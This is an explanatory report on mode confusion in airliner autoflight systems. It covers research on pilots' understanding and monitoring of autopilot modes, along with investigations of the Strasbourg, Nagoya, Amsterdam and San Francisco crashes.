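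Some misunderstandings of A320 automation come from links between modes that the controls do not show. Airbus distinguishes managed modes, which follow the route in the FMS, from selected modes, which follow the settings on the panel. A pilot pushes the altitude knob for a managed climb and pulls it for a selected one. A managed vertical mode is available only when the lateral mode is also managed, so if the aircraft is flying a selected heading, pushing the knob does not start a climb. In *A Second Interview Excerpt*, an A320 pilot describes pushing the knob, wondering about thirty seconds later why the aircraft isn't climbing, and only then looking at the annunciator and remembering to pull.

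Pilots keep learning these systems after their training ends. Hutchins (2007), in *Measuring Change in Pilots' Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight*, followed 15 pilots who were moving to the A320 from older types. He interviewed them in their first days of training, after a few months of airline flying, after about a year and after about 18 months. He counted how often 22 automation terms came up and which ones the pilots used in similar contexts. The pilots mastered selected modes first. At 18 months, their understanding of the more complex managed modes was still changing.

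The most difficult mode was managed descent (DES). The FMS calculates a path that meets every restriction along the route and lets the aircraft keep to the planned speeds with its engines at idle. The path depends on both height and speed, so a pilot has to consider them together to understand what the mode is doing. Hutchins concluded that the pilots still did not fully understand it after 18 months, but only seven of the 15 remained in the study by then, and counting words is an indirect way to measure understanding.

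### Explaining other crews' surprises

More recently, researchers have tested pilots' knowledge by asking them to explain why the automation behaved as it did. For *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of events in which properly working automation had surprised a crew. Of the questionnaires, 178 were usable. All the pilots received the takeoff event, and each of the other events went to half of them. The last column shows the share of pilots whose explanations were all acceptable.

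| What happened | Why | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After a sharp turn towards the localizer, the aircraft flew through it | The angle or speed was too great for the bank the autopilot could use | 83% |
| The aircraft began to level off, the crew dialled in a lower altitude, and the climb continued | Altitude capture had begun and did not respond to the new altitude | 49% |
| The crew selected a turn just after takeoff, but the aircraft flew straight on | The automation does not allow turns below a certain height | 48% |
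| The crew entered a new runway, but the aircraft kept its old heading | The change left a gap in the programmed route | 29% |
| The aircraft missed an altitude restriction although the crew had programmed it correctly | The FMS could not meet it from that position, height and speed | 21% |

The localizer event was the only one most pilots could explain. It is also the one a pilot would recognise from flying by hand, because a human who turns too late at too high a speed overshoots in the same way. The two middle events involve rules that have no equivalent in manual flight. The last two depend on how the FMS stores and uses its data, little of which the pilots can see.

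Mauro and colleagues found no significant relation between a pilot's score and rank, years of flying, flight hours or source of automation training. Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft did slightly worse, though this may have been chance. The captains averaged 9,435 hours in automated aircraft and the first officers 2,080. If flying the aircraft taught pilots how the automation works, a difference that large should have shown in the scores.

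Pilots' conceptions of the FMS did predict their scores, accounting for about 29% of the variation. Those who considered it more predictable gave better explanations, but this may be because pilots who understand the rules naturally find the system predictable. As a group, captains rated the FMS as more predictable and more understandable than first officers did, but they did not explain it any better.

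The test's events did not always match the aircraft a pilot flew, and their descriptions allowed for several causes. Pilots gave only 1.5 explanations per event on average, although the instructions asked for as many as possible, so some may have known more than they wrote. These problems probably lowered scores overall, but they don't obviously explain why pilots with 9,000 hours did no better than those with 2,000.

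### Why flying the aircraft does not fill the gaps

Airlines have often relied on pilots to finish learning the automation in service. Woods and Sarter report that training managers told them, in effect, that crews learn a set of basic modes in training and "the rest of the system on the line". But line flying is a poor way to learn the rest, partly because difficult situations seldom arise and partly because pilots can avoid them. A pilot who finds VNAV confusing can switch to a simpler panel mode, which is sensible at the time but means learning nothing more about VNAV. Sarter and Woods found that pilots settled into a small set of familiar methods. Mumaw (2000), in *What's it doing now?*, a presentation from Boeing's human-factors group, described the same limited repertoire and added that pilots had no underlying framework for reasoning about the system.

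When an odd situation does arise, the pilot may learn little from it. Mumaw pointed out that on the line there is usually no instructor to explain a surprise, and that the system is so complex it can seem inconsistent. The displays can also mislead. On the 737, if VNAV levels off at an intermediate altitude set on the panel, the annunciator shows ALT HOLD as the vertical mode, although VNAV is still engaged. The only clue is the neighbouring thrust code, which reads FMC SPD. A pilot who reads the display in the natural way will conclude that VNAV has disengaged. Researchers have used eye tracking to study whether pilots look at these codes at all.

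Some pilots can recite a rule but do not bring it to mind when they need it, a problem psychologists call inert knowledge. Sarter and Woods first saw this in training, where a pilot could describe what the autothrottle does during takeoff but struggled to apply that knowledge to an aborted takeoff. In their experiment, three of the 20 pilots knew how the autothrottle modes worked well enough to pass a written test, but still did not disconnect the autothrottle.

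Other pilots did not know that they had gaps in their knowledge. Sarter and Woods call these pilots miscalibrated, meaning that their confidence does not match their knowledge. One said after the flight, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots with line experience had more trouble in the simulator than the survey answers of similar pilots suggested. The two groups were different people, so the comparison only suggests miscalibration. Still, it is a reason for caution about the survey's finding that pilots with over 1,200 hours were much more likely to say they understood every mode. In Mauro and colleagues' study, only 4.6% of pilots said they knew a small or very small amount about automation, although most of the sample could not explain the runway change or the VNAV descent.

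### How routine flying simplifies the rules

Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, tried to explain which rules pilots would get wrong. He wrote out the conditions under which four vertical modes on the 737 arm, engage or disengage. This took 44 rules, and he estimated that a pilot would have to remember more than 100, or even 200, for the whole autopilot.

His first idea was that pilots would fail on the rules that took the most checking. One rule states that vertical speed mode engages if altitude capture has begun, the pilot changes the altitude on the panel, and the change is greater than 100 feet. Someone applying this rule can stop at the first condition that turns out to be false. If each is as likely to be true as false, the first always needs checking, the second half the time and the third a quarter of the time:

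1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75 checks on average

On a 737, this rule could also produce the continued climb that half of Mauro and colleagues' pilots failed to explain, since vertical speed mode would keep the aircraft climbing. The score could rank rules by complexity, but Javaux found that it did not predict which ones pilots would misremember or how.

Javaux had more success with frequency, arguing that pilots' memory gradually drops a condition that is almost always met and keeps the simpler rule. To engage altitude hold, for example, the pilot must press its button and the aircraft must not be following the glideslope. The second condition is met nearly every time a pilot presses the button. If it were met 99 times in 100 (an illustrative figure), a pilot who had forgotten it would be corrected only one time in 100, close to the ground with a controller waiting. Javaux describes the pilot pressing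 the button repeatedly, without success.

The aborted takeoff fits this account. According to Javaux, pilots usually practise it in the simulator at high speed, near the point beyond which they must continue, because stopping is most dangerous then. Pulling back the levers always works at those speeds, so pilots learn the right habit for the worst case but have no chance to discover that the rule differs below 64 knots.

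This gets worse because pilots who see several modes behave alike tend to remember one general rule for all of them. Level change, vertical speed and takeoff modes all switch to altitude capture as the aircraft nears its target altitude. With both autopilots engaged, go-around mode does so only if the target was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began and the stabilizer (the adjustable tail surface that keeps the aircraft balanced) is in a suitable position. Both conditions are nearly always met. A pilot who has forgotten them, and reasonably assumes that go-around mode follows the general rule, may not check that the aircraft is levelling off, and it could climb through the altitude the controller assigned.

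Javaux called these results preliminary. His estimates of how often each condition arises came from instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena, who also confirmed some of the gaps he predicted, so this was not an independent test. In later work, including *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems* (2002), he described the process as implicit learning, in which people pick up regularities from experience without trying to. On his account, many hours of uneventful flying might strengthen a wrong belief, since nearly every flight confirms it.

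Most of the detailed figures come from 737s, 757s and A320s of the 1980s and 1990s, and manufacturers have since changed the software and displays. Concern about pilots' understanding has persisted, however. In 2014 the Flight Safety Foundation, as quoted by Air Facts, wrote that many pilots poorly understand aspects of autoflight modes, partly because training emphasises "button pushing". *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) tested ways to teach autopilot logic to general aviation pilots.

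The Sabena pilots could not have learned all the rules through study alone. Javaux found that the rules for a single mode were scattered across several sections of the 737's operations manual, which was sometimes incomplete or wrong. To finish his list of 44 rules, he also needed the maintenance training manual, interviews with instructors and an engineer, and several simulator sessions.

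## Do pilots notice the modes displayed in front of them?

Pilots often do not look at the annunciator when a mode changes, and even a pilot who knows every mode rule can miss the change. Those who do look may still not realise what the aircraft will do next, because they may not know the rule behind the new code. Questionnaires cannot distinguish failing to notice a change from failing to understand it, so researchers have recorded pilots' eye movements in simulators.

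### One hour in a 747 simulator

Sarter, Mumaw and the psychologist Christopher Wickens published such a study on the Boeing 747-400 in 2007. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the 747-400 in their jobs, each flew a one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles. An experimenter acted as the second pilot, and a controller gave instructions that would complicate the use of the automation, such as a new cruising altitude or a turn off the programmed route.

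The researchers also falsified the annunciator three times, once in the climb and twice in the descent. Each time, it spent several minutes displaying a pitch or autothrottle mode that did not belong in that phase of flight, while the aircraft kept flying as before.

The FAA-funded *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reports that the pilots spent 31% of their time looking at the main flight display and 25% at the map display, but only 2.5% at the annunciator. Their glances at the annunciator lasted 0.40 seconds on average, against 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same display. Over an hour, 2.5% is 90 seconds, or about 225 glances, which averages one every 16 seconds. If the pilots had spaced their glances evenly, they would have seen every mode change within 20 seconds.

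They missed about a third of them. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, a NASA report, give the share of changes that pilots had not looked at after 20 seconds:

| How the mode changed | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot selected it | 34% |
| It changed automatically, as the pilot would expect | 31% |
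| It changed automatically and was less expected | 40% |

The pilots checked their own selections no more reliably than they checked the expected automatic changes. This matters because a pilot can select one mode and get another, and the difference would appear on the annunciator.

These percentages are probably the source of a figure in the 2004 paper that Rosenkrans quotes. In it, Boeing researchers wrote that 30–40% of mode changes go undetected, even though a green box appears around each new code. Mumaw co-wrote that paper, and the range closely matches the 747-400 results, so it is unlikely to be independent evidence. Eye tracking also can't establish whether a pilot detected a change. A pilot may notice one from the corner of an eye or feel the aircraft respond, and may also look straight at a code without taking it in.

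### Announcing a mode without looking at it

Many airlines ask pilots to check each mode change on the annunciator and then say it aloud, so that both pilots know about it. In a 2006 study reviewed by Mumaw and colleagues, Björklund and colleagues tested whether crews did this. Six crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice, swapping roles for the second flight. The modes changed 521 times, and the researchers had eye-tracking data for 418 of these changes.

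Pilots looked at the annunciator within ten seconds of 47% of those changes, and between ten and twenty seconds after another 13%. They did not look within twenty seconds of the remaining 40%. When pilots had not looked in the first ten seconds, they looked in the next ten only about a quarter of the time (13% out of 53%). As in the 747-400 study, it made little difference whether the pilot or the automation had changed the mode.

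The crews made only 146 callouts, and in 114 of them the pilot spoke before looking at the annunciator. A pilot who announces a mode immediately after pressing the button is telling the other pilot what should happen. This is useful, but it doesn't confirm that the mode has engaged, though the other pilot may think it does.

The 40% is the share of changes an individual pilot missed, but a crew has two pilots. The pilot flying looked at 56% of the changes and the other pilot at 65%. If they had looked independently of each other, they would both have missed the same change only about 15% of the time (0.44 × 0.35). Real crews may miss more, because pilots do not seem to divide the displays between them. In a 2017 study by Jarvis, 17 Boeing 737 crews flew approaches by hand and on autopilot. With the autopilot on, the pilot flying looked less at the attitude indicator, which shows pitch and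 bank, and more at the navigation display, and the other pilot's gaze shifted in the same way.

Other experiments have found that pilots look at the annunciator much more. Dill and Young (2015) recorded ten airline crews flying approaches in a NASA simulator. The pilot flying looked at the annunciator every 9.5 seconds on average, and the other pilot every 4.1 seconds. In a study of A320 crews by Lefrancois and colleagues, both pilots spent 16% of a go-around looking at it. Pilots may well look more often when they are near the ground and several modes are changing at once, which would make the 2.5% a poor guide to those phases of flight.

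### Why the codes are easy to miss

Pilots may miss a mode change partly because of how the annunciator looks. A new mode changes a few small letters at the top of a display where the speed and altitude scales are also moving. A green box marks the change for about ten seconds, and a pilot who is typing on the keyboard unit or looking at a chart may miss it.

The numbers below the annunciator also seem more useful than the modes. Pilots can tell from speed, altitude and pitch whether the aircraft is doing what they want, and they check these far more often. In a study by Diez and colleagues (2001), five Boeing 777 pilots flew a desktop simulator while researchers interrupted them six times to ask what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude, speed and engine power well, but were much worse on the thrust and pitch modes. They often knew that some mode was engaged but not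 which one, especially within VNAV. Relying on the numbers fails when two modes behave alike at first and then diverge, as in the Virgin Australia climb.

Pilots select a mode by pressing a button on the mode control panel, but they have to look down at the main flight display to see whether the mode has engaged. Mumaw listed this separation among Boeing's concerns in 2000. The panel's own lamps are closer to the pilot's hand and easy to accept as confirmation.

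Sometimes the only sign of a problem is that something is missing from the display. On the approach to Los Angeles in the 747-400 study, the glideslope failed, and the only indication was that its pointer disappeared. A pilot would have had to be looking for the pointer to notice. Mumaw and colleagues give a similar example, in which a controller has sent an aircraft back towards its programmed route on a fixed heading. If the crew has not armed LNAV, the aircraft flies straight across the route, and the only earlier clue is a blank space where the armed code should be.

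Whether pilots notice a mode change probably depends most on whether they expect it. The A320 pilots in Leveson's account watched the displays where they expected a change, and Mumaw and colleagues describe monitoring in general as a cycle in which pilots predict what an instrument should read, look at it, and investigate if the reading is different. This is efficient, but it gives pilots no reason to check for changes they don't know can happen, such as vertical speed mode reverting to level change. In the 747-400 study, pilots missed more of the less expected changes, although the difference between 31% and 40% is modest.

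Expectation can also affect what people see when they do look. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), almost half of the people following the action in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Casner and Schooler (2015) found that pilots' minds also wander, and in laboratory studies, performance on a monitoring task can decline within 15 minutes. Mumaw and colleagues conclude that telling pilots to be more vigilant will not solve the problem.

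Researchers know less about what good monitoring looks like. Sarter found 20 eye-tracking studies of pilots, but only five collected data on how pilots monitor the automation. Mumaw and colleagues looked for a pattern of eye movements that distinguishes skilled airline pilots and did not find one. A 2021 experiment by Zaal and colleagues suggests that good monitoring may depend on the task instead of following a fixed pattern. Nineteen 737 first officers had to meet restrictions along a route and extend the flaps at the right times. Those who succeeded looked more at the display with the information they needed for each task, while the gaze of the others did not clearly shift between tasks. A NASA tutorial by Billman et al. (2025) follows this approach and teaches monitoring as asking questions and testing expectations.

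Most of the detailed results on mode changes are about twenty years old, but they probably still apply to many aircraft. Mumaw writes in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* that the interfaces of the newest jets have changed little.

### Looking without understanding

In the 747-400 study, eleven pilots looked at the first falsified mode code and ten looked at each of the other two, but in those 31 cases a pilot said the mode was wrong only once. Mumaw and colleagues suggest that the pilots either did not take in the code or did not understand the mode well enough to see that it was wrong. They may also have noticed something odd and ignored it because the aircraft was flying correctly. False codes that don't affect the flight are therefore a weak test of whether pilots would respond to a real problem.

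Another event in the same flight did affect the aircraft, and the annunciator was telling the truth:

1. The controller changed the cruising altitude, and the pilot entered the new one on the keyboard unit.
2. VNAV went into a mode called VNAV ALT, which holds the present altitude.
3. In this mode, the aircraft does not start down when it reaches the point where the FMS has planned the descent. The pilot has to do something first to get back to VNAV PTH, the mode that follows the planned path.

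Only four of the 20 pilots made sure they were in VNAV PTH before that point. Of the other 16, nine looked at the code VNAV ALT during the cruise but did nothing. The remaining seven either did not look or had gaps in their eye-tracking data. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that many pilots were surprised when the aircraft stayed level and did not understand why. Some may have noticed that VNAV was engaged but not which version. Others may have read the whole code without knowing what it meant for the descent.

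Those nine pilots had already looked at the annunciator, so a rule to look more often would not have helped them. Eye tracking alone could not have identified the problem. Mumaw and Billman recommend combining it with what pilots say, what they do and how well they can explain each mode. They consider taking the right action at the right time the strongest evidence that a pilot has understood.

### 3.2 degrees or 3,200 feet a minute

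Pilots can also notice that the aircraft is behaving strangely without connecting this to the mode. Johnson and Pritchett (1995) tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, using the A320's shared selector for vertical speed and flight path angle. They based the test on what investigators suspected had happened in a 1992 crash near Strasbourg.

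Twelve airline pilots with an average of 9,800 flight hours flew approaches in a simple simulator. They watched a head-up display, a glass screen that shows flight data against the view outside, and had a main flight display and a panel to one side. To make the pilots concentrate on finding the runway, the researchers told them that the study was testing the head-up display in poor visibility. The pilots called out each panel setting, and an experimenter acting as the second pilot entered it.

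On the fourth approach the experimenter selected vertical speed instead of flight path angle, so the aircraft began to descend at 3,200 feet a minute instead of at an angle of 3.2 degrees. The main flight display and the panel correctly showed the vertical speed mode. The head-up display showed no modes, but it showed the steep path and the figure −3200. There was no ground proximity warning.

| What the pilot did | Pilots |
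|---|---|
| Noticed the nose drop at once and asked for the right mode | 1 |
| Took control after losing about 1,500 feet | 1 |
| Took control after losing about 2,800 feet, too low to avoid the ground | 6 |
| Took no action before the aircraft hit the ground | 4 |

At 3,200 feet a minute, a loss of 2,800 feet takes a little over 50 seconds. During that time, all the pilots were worried by the descent and the rising speed, and some asked for speed brakes or a slightly shallower angle. Those requests would have made sense in flight path angle mode, but in vertical speed mode, changing 3.2 to 2.8 would still have left the aircraft descending at 2,800 feet a minute. The pilots who took control were reacting to the descent and had not worked out its cause.

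This is almost certainly the experiment in which, according to Rosenkrans, 11 of 12 pilots left the intended flight path after "uncommanded" mode changes that the annunciator displayed normally. But eleven is the number of pilots who never identified the wrong mode. Johnson and Pritchett count ten who did not detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft was well off its path. "Uncommanded" is also misleading, because a person selected the wrong mode. The experiment therefore tested whether one pilot would catch another's mistake.

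The result probably overstates how often airline crews would miss such an error. None of the 12 pilots had flown an A320 or used a head-up display in an aircraft, and the researchers had deliberately drawn their attention away from the panel. Because an experimenter made the entries, the pilots also couldn't notice the mistake while turning the knob themselves. Johnson and Pritchett found no significant difference between pilots with many and few flight hours, but 12 pilots are too few to rule out a difference.

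## How did mode confusion contribute to accidents?

Mode confusion has contributed to several fatal airliner crashes, usually together with a hurried approach, missed checks or a fault elsewhere in the aircraft. Official investigators have reconstructed four in detail: Strasbourg in 1992, Nagoya in 1994, Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013. All four happened on approach, when the aircraft is close to the ground and the crew is busy.

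### Strasbourg, 1992

The crash behind Johnson and Pritchett's experiment happened on the evening of 20 January 1992. An Air Inter Airbus A320 from Lyon was descending towards Strasbourg in darkness and cloud when it flew into a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives the findings of a commission of inquiry.

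The crew had planned to approach the runway from one end, guided by radio beams, and then circle round to land from the other. The controller expected them to approach that other end directly, using a beacon that gives direction and distance but no vertical guidance. Neither side realised this until the aircraft was too high and fast for the direct approach. To avoid a wait, the crew changed their plan and let the controller steer them round by radar. They turned too tightly and were still to the left of the approach course when they reached the point where the descent was to start.

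With no glideslope to follow, the pilots had to select the descent themselves, and the captain had briefed an angle of 3.3 degrees. The rate of descent for a given angle depends on the speed over the ground:

rate of descent = ground speed × tan(angle)

At 145 knots, a common approach speed, an aircraft descending at 3.3 degrees loses about 850 feet a minute. In vertical speed mode, the digits 33 mean 3,300 feet a minute, nearly four times as much, and the aircraft did descend at that rate. Its ground speed was about 170 knots, so it descended at an angle of about 11 degrees.

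The panel made the two values easy to confuse. Each click of the selector knob changed the target by 0.1 degrees in one mode and by 100 feet a minute in the other, so 33 clicks produced either 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet a minute. The digits in the window were three times as large as the letters that named the mode. The button that switched modes was some distance from the knob, and an identical button right beside the knob switched the altitude display to metres.

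The flight recorder did not store whether the autopilot was in vertical speed or flight path angle mode, so the investigators had to infer it. The A320's autopilot lowers the nose at a fixed rate until the descent is within a certain margin of the target, and then eases off. On this flight the margin was 1,050 feet a minute, and the autopilot eased off at about 2,250 feet a minute, which implies a target of 3,300. If the pilots had selected the steepest possible angle, 9.9 degrees, the autopilot would have eased off at about 1,965 feet a minute and settled at about 3,050. The commission concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode, and that this had not changed since before the final turn. The fixed rate also helps to explain why nobody felt anything odd at first, since a gentle descent would have begun with the same push, only for less time.

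The commission could not establish why the captain had selected 33, but it kept three explanations:

- He believed he was in flight path angle mode. He may have forgotten to switch, or pressed the metres button by mistake. The commission rated this "quite probable".
- He knew he was in vertical speed mode but dialled in the number from his briefing without thinking about its units. The commission also rated this "quite probable".
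- The panel was faulty. The commission thought this very improbable, although another Air Inter A320 had such a fault eight months later. It was the only known case in about 1.4 million A320 flying hours.

Air Inter's procedure called for angle mode before the final turn. The captain may have delayed the change because the controller was giving him headings, which are easier to follow in the other mode. The recording therefore doesn't fit Leveson's suspected sequence, in which a crew switches out of angle mode because of the headings. The second explanation is a mode error without mode confusion, so the crew may not have been confused about the mode even in the best-known example of mode confusion.

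Whatever the cause of the selection, the pilots had 58 seconds to notice its effects:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 58 | The descent begins |
| 44 | The rate of descent passes 1,000 feet a minute |
| 40 | The rate passes 2,000 feet a minute and its display turns amber; the nose is more than 5 degrees down |
| 32 | The aircraft drops below the correct path |
| 28 | The captain sees the speed rising and extends the speed brakes |
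| 18 | The aircraft passes a checkpoint about 550 feet below the minimum height; neither pilot calls out the check |
| 16 | The captain remarks that they will have to watch the descent |
| 1 | An automatic voice calls out 200 feet |

The annunciator correctly showed vertical speed mode. The usual box drew attention to the new code, but the crew expected a mode change because they had just left altitude hold, and only the letters inside the box differed from what they expected. The commission estimated that a pilot must look within about two degrees of the letters to read them. The main flight display repeated the selected heading, altitude and speed but not the selected vertical value. Its vertical speed needle stopped at 2,000 feet a minute, and beyond that rate the crew had to read two amber digits.

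The flight director was falsely reassuring because its bars stayed centred while the autopilot followed its target exactly. Speed brakes are a reasonable response to rising speed in a normal descent, and some pilots in Johnson and Pritchett's study asked for them in the same situation. The automation would have abandoned the selected descent rate only at 204 knots, and the captain reacted at 192.

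Both pilots were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on the type, and neither had flown an aircraft with computer displays before. The commission cited research by René Amalberti suggesting that pilots need about 800 hours on such an aircraft to form a clear idea of what they do and don't know about it.

The commission could not show that the panel's design had caused the accident, though it thought the design made this kind of error more likely. Certification had not revealed the problem. Observers noted 97 crew errors on 70 test flights but attributed no misunderstanding of the modes to the flight deck's unfamiliar features. In its conclusions, the commission listed several reasons why the crew did not notice the descent, in no order of importance. The displays gave only a weak warning, and the pilots barely spoke to each other, skipped many required callouts, changed their plan late,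 and concentrated on getting back to the approach course.

The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which French rules did not require. The airline had tested early versions in the 1970s and rejected them because of false alarms. A simulation showed that a warning would have sounded 18 seconds before impact. Crews take five or six seconds to react, and the autopilot needs seven more to stop the descent, so there was just enough time. The commission warned against relying on this calculation because, at the speeds this crew flew, the approach would also have set off false alarms earlier, and pilots who had learned to ignore them might have ignored the real one. In two similar earlier incidents, however, the warning had alerted the crew that they were in the wrong mode.

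### Moscow, 1991, and Nagoya, 1994

An airliner's tail has two kinds of surface that raise or lower the nose. The pilot's control column moves the elevators, which are fairly small and respond quickly. They are attached to the horizontal stabilizer, which is much larger and moves slowly. The autopilot normally uses the stabilizer to relieve the elevators of a steady load. If a pilot pushes the column forward while the autopilot is commanding a climb, the elevators can push the nose down while the stabilizer pushes it up.

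On 11 February 1991, a controller at Moscow told the crew of an Interflug Airbus A310 to abandon their landing at about 1,550 feet because the runway was occupied. The crew selected go-around mode, which climbs the aircraft away from the runway at high thrust. The captain thought the nose was too high and pushed the column forward, apparently believing that this would disconnect the autopilot. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the autopilot moved the stabilizer in the opposite direction to his elevator commands.

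In go-around mode, force on the column did not disconnect the autopilot. When the aircraft reached its selected altitude, the mode changed and the same force disconnected the autopilot, but the pilots did not notice. The engines were now at high thrust and the stabilizer was set strongly nose-up. Over the next six minutes, the aircraft climbed steeply and stalled four times before the crew reduced thrust, changed the stabilizer setting and regained control. Nobody was hurt, and the German investigators found no technical fault.

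Just over three years later, on 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R was approaching Nagoya with the first officer flying by hand. Japan's investigators tell the story in the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996). The University of Bielefeld hosts an English copy, whose timeline gives the clock times of the first steps:

1. The first officer accidentally touched the go-around lever on the thrust controls. The flight director changed to go-around mode and thrust increased, so the aircraft rose above the glideslope.
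2. At 11:14:10 UTC, the captain told him that he had triggered the lever, and two seconds later told him to disengage it. The first officer acknowledged, but the mode did not change.
3. At 11:14:18, both autopilots were engaged almost simultaneously, presumably to help regain the glideslope. They took up the mode that was already in force, which was go-around.
4. The first officer was still pushing the column forward to get down to the runway. At 11:14:20, the stabilizer began moving nose-up from its setting of 5.3 degrees.
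5. The stabilizer continued to its full nose-up position. The first officer found the column very heavy, and probably tried to relieve the load with his trim switch.

The pilots eventually disconnected the autopilots, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. As the aircraft slowed, its stall protection automatically added thrust, which also pushed the nose up because the engines hang below the wings. The captain took over, could not lower the nose, and decided to go around, which added still more thrust. The nose rose to about 50 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and crashed about a minute and a half after the autopilots had engaged. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

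The captain knew the aircraft was in go-around mode. He had noticed the lever at once, and he mentioned the mode again while the first officer was pushing. But the crew evidently did not understand how the autopilot would respond to the pushing, which is the second form of mode confusion in the definition that Rosenkrans quotes. Calling out the annunciator codes would not have corrected this misunderstanding, because they showed only the mode. No warning directly alerted the crew that the stabilizer and elevators were working against each other.

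The Japanese commission listed a dozen factors that together caused the accident. Several concern the automation: the lever was easy to touch by accident, there was no warning about the stabilizer, and Airbus's manuals did not clearly explain what would happen if a pilot pushed against the autopilot. Others concern the crew, including the captain's delay in taking control and poor coordination between the two pilots. The commission also noted that Airbus had already recommended, but not required, a modification that would let a hard push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode. China Airlines planned to install it when the flight control computers next needed repair.

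The Interflug passengers survived largely because their aircraft was higher. The A310 first stalled at about 5,500 feet and lost some 4,000 feet before it began to climb again, whereas the A300 at Nagoya never reached 2,000 feet. Pilots also fought the stabilizer in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, but in those accidents a faulty sensor triggered software that the crews had not selected.

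### Amsterdam, 2009

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 stalled and crashed just short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing four crew members and five passengers. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to a false height reading.

The 737 has two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground by bouncing a radio signal off it. The autothrottle normally uses the left one. Just before landing, when the aircraft is below about 27 feet with its landing flaps extended, the autothrottle enters a mode called retard flare, which closes the thrust levers for touchdown. On this flight the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet while the aircraft was at about 2,000 feet. The system treated the reading as valid, so the autothrottle entered retard flare and reduced the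 engines to idle.

The right-hand autopilot, which used the working right altimeter, kept flying the aircraft along the glideslope. Because the engines were at idle, it could do so only by gradually raising the nose, which slowed the aircraft further.

The crew knew the left altimeter was unreliable because the fault had caused trouble earlier in the descent. Since the autopilot in use relied on the other altimeter, they had little reason to connect the fault with the thrust. Dekker (2009), who studied the crew's actions for the Board, points out that no cockpit indication was unique to retard flare mode. The annunciator showed RETARD, which also appears when the autothrottle closes the levers in an ordinary descent. The crew had no failure flag or warning light either.

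The mode change was also hard to notice because the crew had an ordinary reason to expect idle thrust. Controllers had brought the aircraft in close to the runway, so it had to descend to the glideslope from above. The Board's map of the approach, reproduced in AeroSafety World, shows that the crew selected vertical speed mode and the autothrottle entered retard flare within the same 14 seconds. A pilot who had just asked for a steeper descent would expect the engines to go to idle. The first sign of trouble was that they stayed there after the aircraft was on the glideslope and had slowed to its approach speed, when thrust should have increased.

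Meanwhile, the crew were running late with their landing checks. They had tried to engage the second autopilot, as the airline trains its pilots to do for this kind of approach. The attempt failed and disconnected the first autopilot, which they then re-engaged. A third pilot was on board as a safeguard because the first officer was still training on the route. All three missed the falling speed and rising nose until the control column began to shake, just below 500 feet.

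The autothrottle then interfered with the recovery. According to the Dutch Safety Board, the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward at once, but the captain took over before he had finished. The autothrottle was still engaged and pulled the levers back to idle. The engines reached full thrust about nine seconds after the warning. Most of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment had overlooked the same autothrottle behaviour when describing an aborted takeoff.

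The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the Board attributed the accident to "a convergence of circumstances" rather than to the automation alone. These included the altimeter fault, the controllers' handling of the approach and the crew's failure to follow procedures. The approach was not stable at 1,000 feet, so the airline's rules required a go-around. According to a summary by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the crew also did not carry out the stall recovery properly.

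According to the flight recorder, the aircraft's altimeter had shown the same fault twice in the previous eight landings, and the aircraft landed safely both times. The fixed rule and the false reading were therefore not enough to cause a crash, even though they reliably produced the unwanted mode.

### San Francisco, 2013

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco in clear weather hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), found that the pilots had switched off automatic speed control without meaning to.

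The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still training on the 777, with an instructor beside him. The runway's glideslope was out of service, so they judged their descent by eye, and the aircraft was too high. The sequence went as follows:

1. The captain selected flight level change, intending to descend faster. The crew had already set the panel to the higher altitude they would need if they abandoned the landing, so the automation started a climb.
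2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
3. Moving the levers by hand in this mode caused the autothrottle to change to HOLD. In HOLD it leaves the levers where the pilot puts them and does not control the speed.
4. He lowered the nose and continued the approach by hand.

The third step involves the 777's autothrottle, whose response after a pilot moves the thrust levers depends on which pitch mode is engaged. If the autothrottle had been in its speed mode, it would have moved the levers forward again to hold the selected 137 knots.

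The autothrottle also has a safeguard that engages it automatically when the speed falls too low, but it does not work in HOLD mode. A pilot who knew about the safeguard but not this exception could reasonably have believed that the autothrottle would keep the aircraft from getting too slow. Joshi and colleagues had warned about partial protections of this kind.

The crew came close to restoring speed control by accident. The captain called for the flight directors to be off. Asiana pilots had an informal practice, not mentioned in the 777's manuals, of turning both off and then turning the instructor's or monitoring pilot's back on. With the autopilot disconnected, having both off would have returned the autothrottle to its speed mode. NTSB presentation slides show that the two switches were never off at the same moment, so the autothrottle stayed in HOLD. The A320 that crashed at Bangalore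 had a similar link between its flight directors and autothrust.

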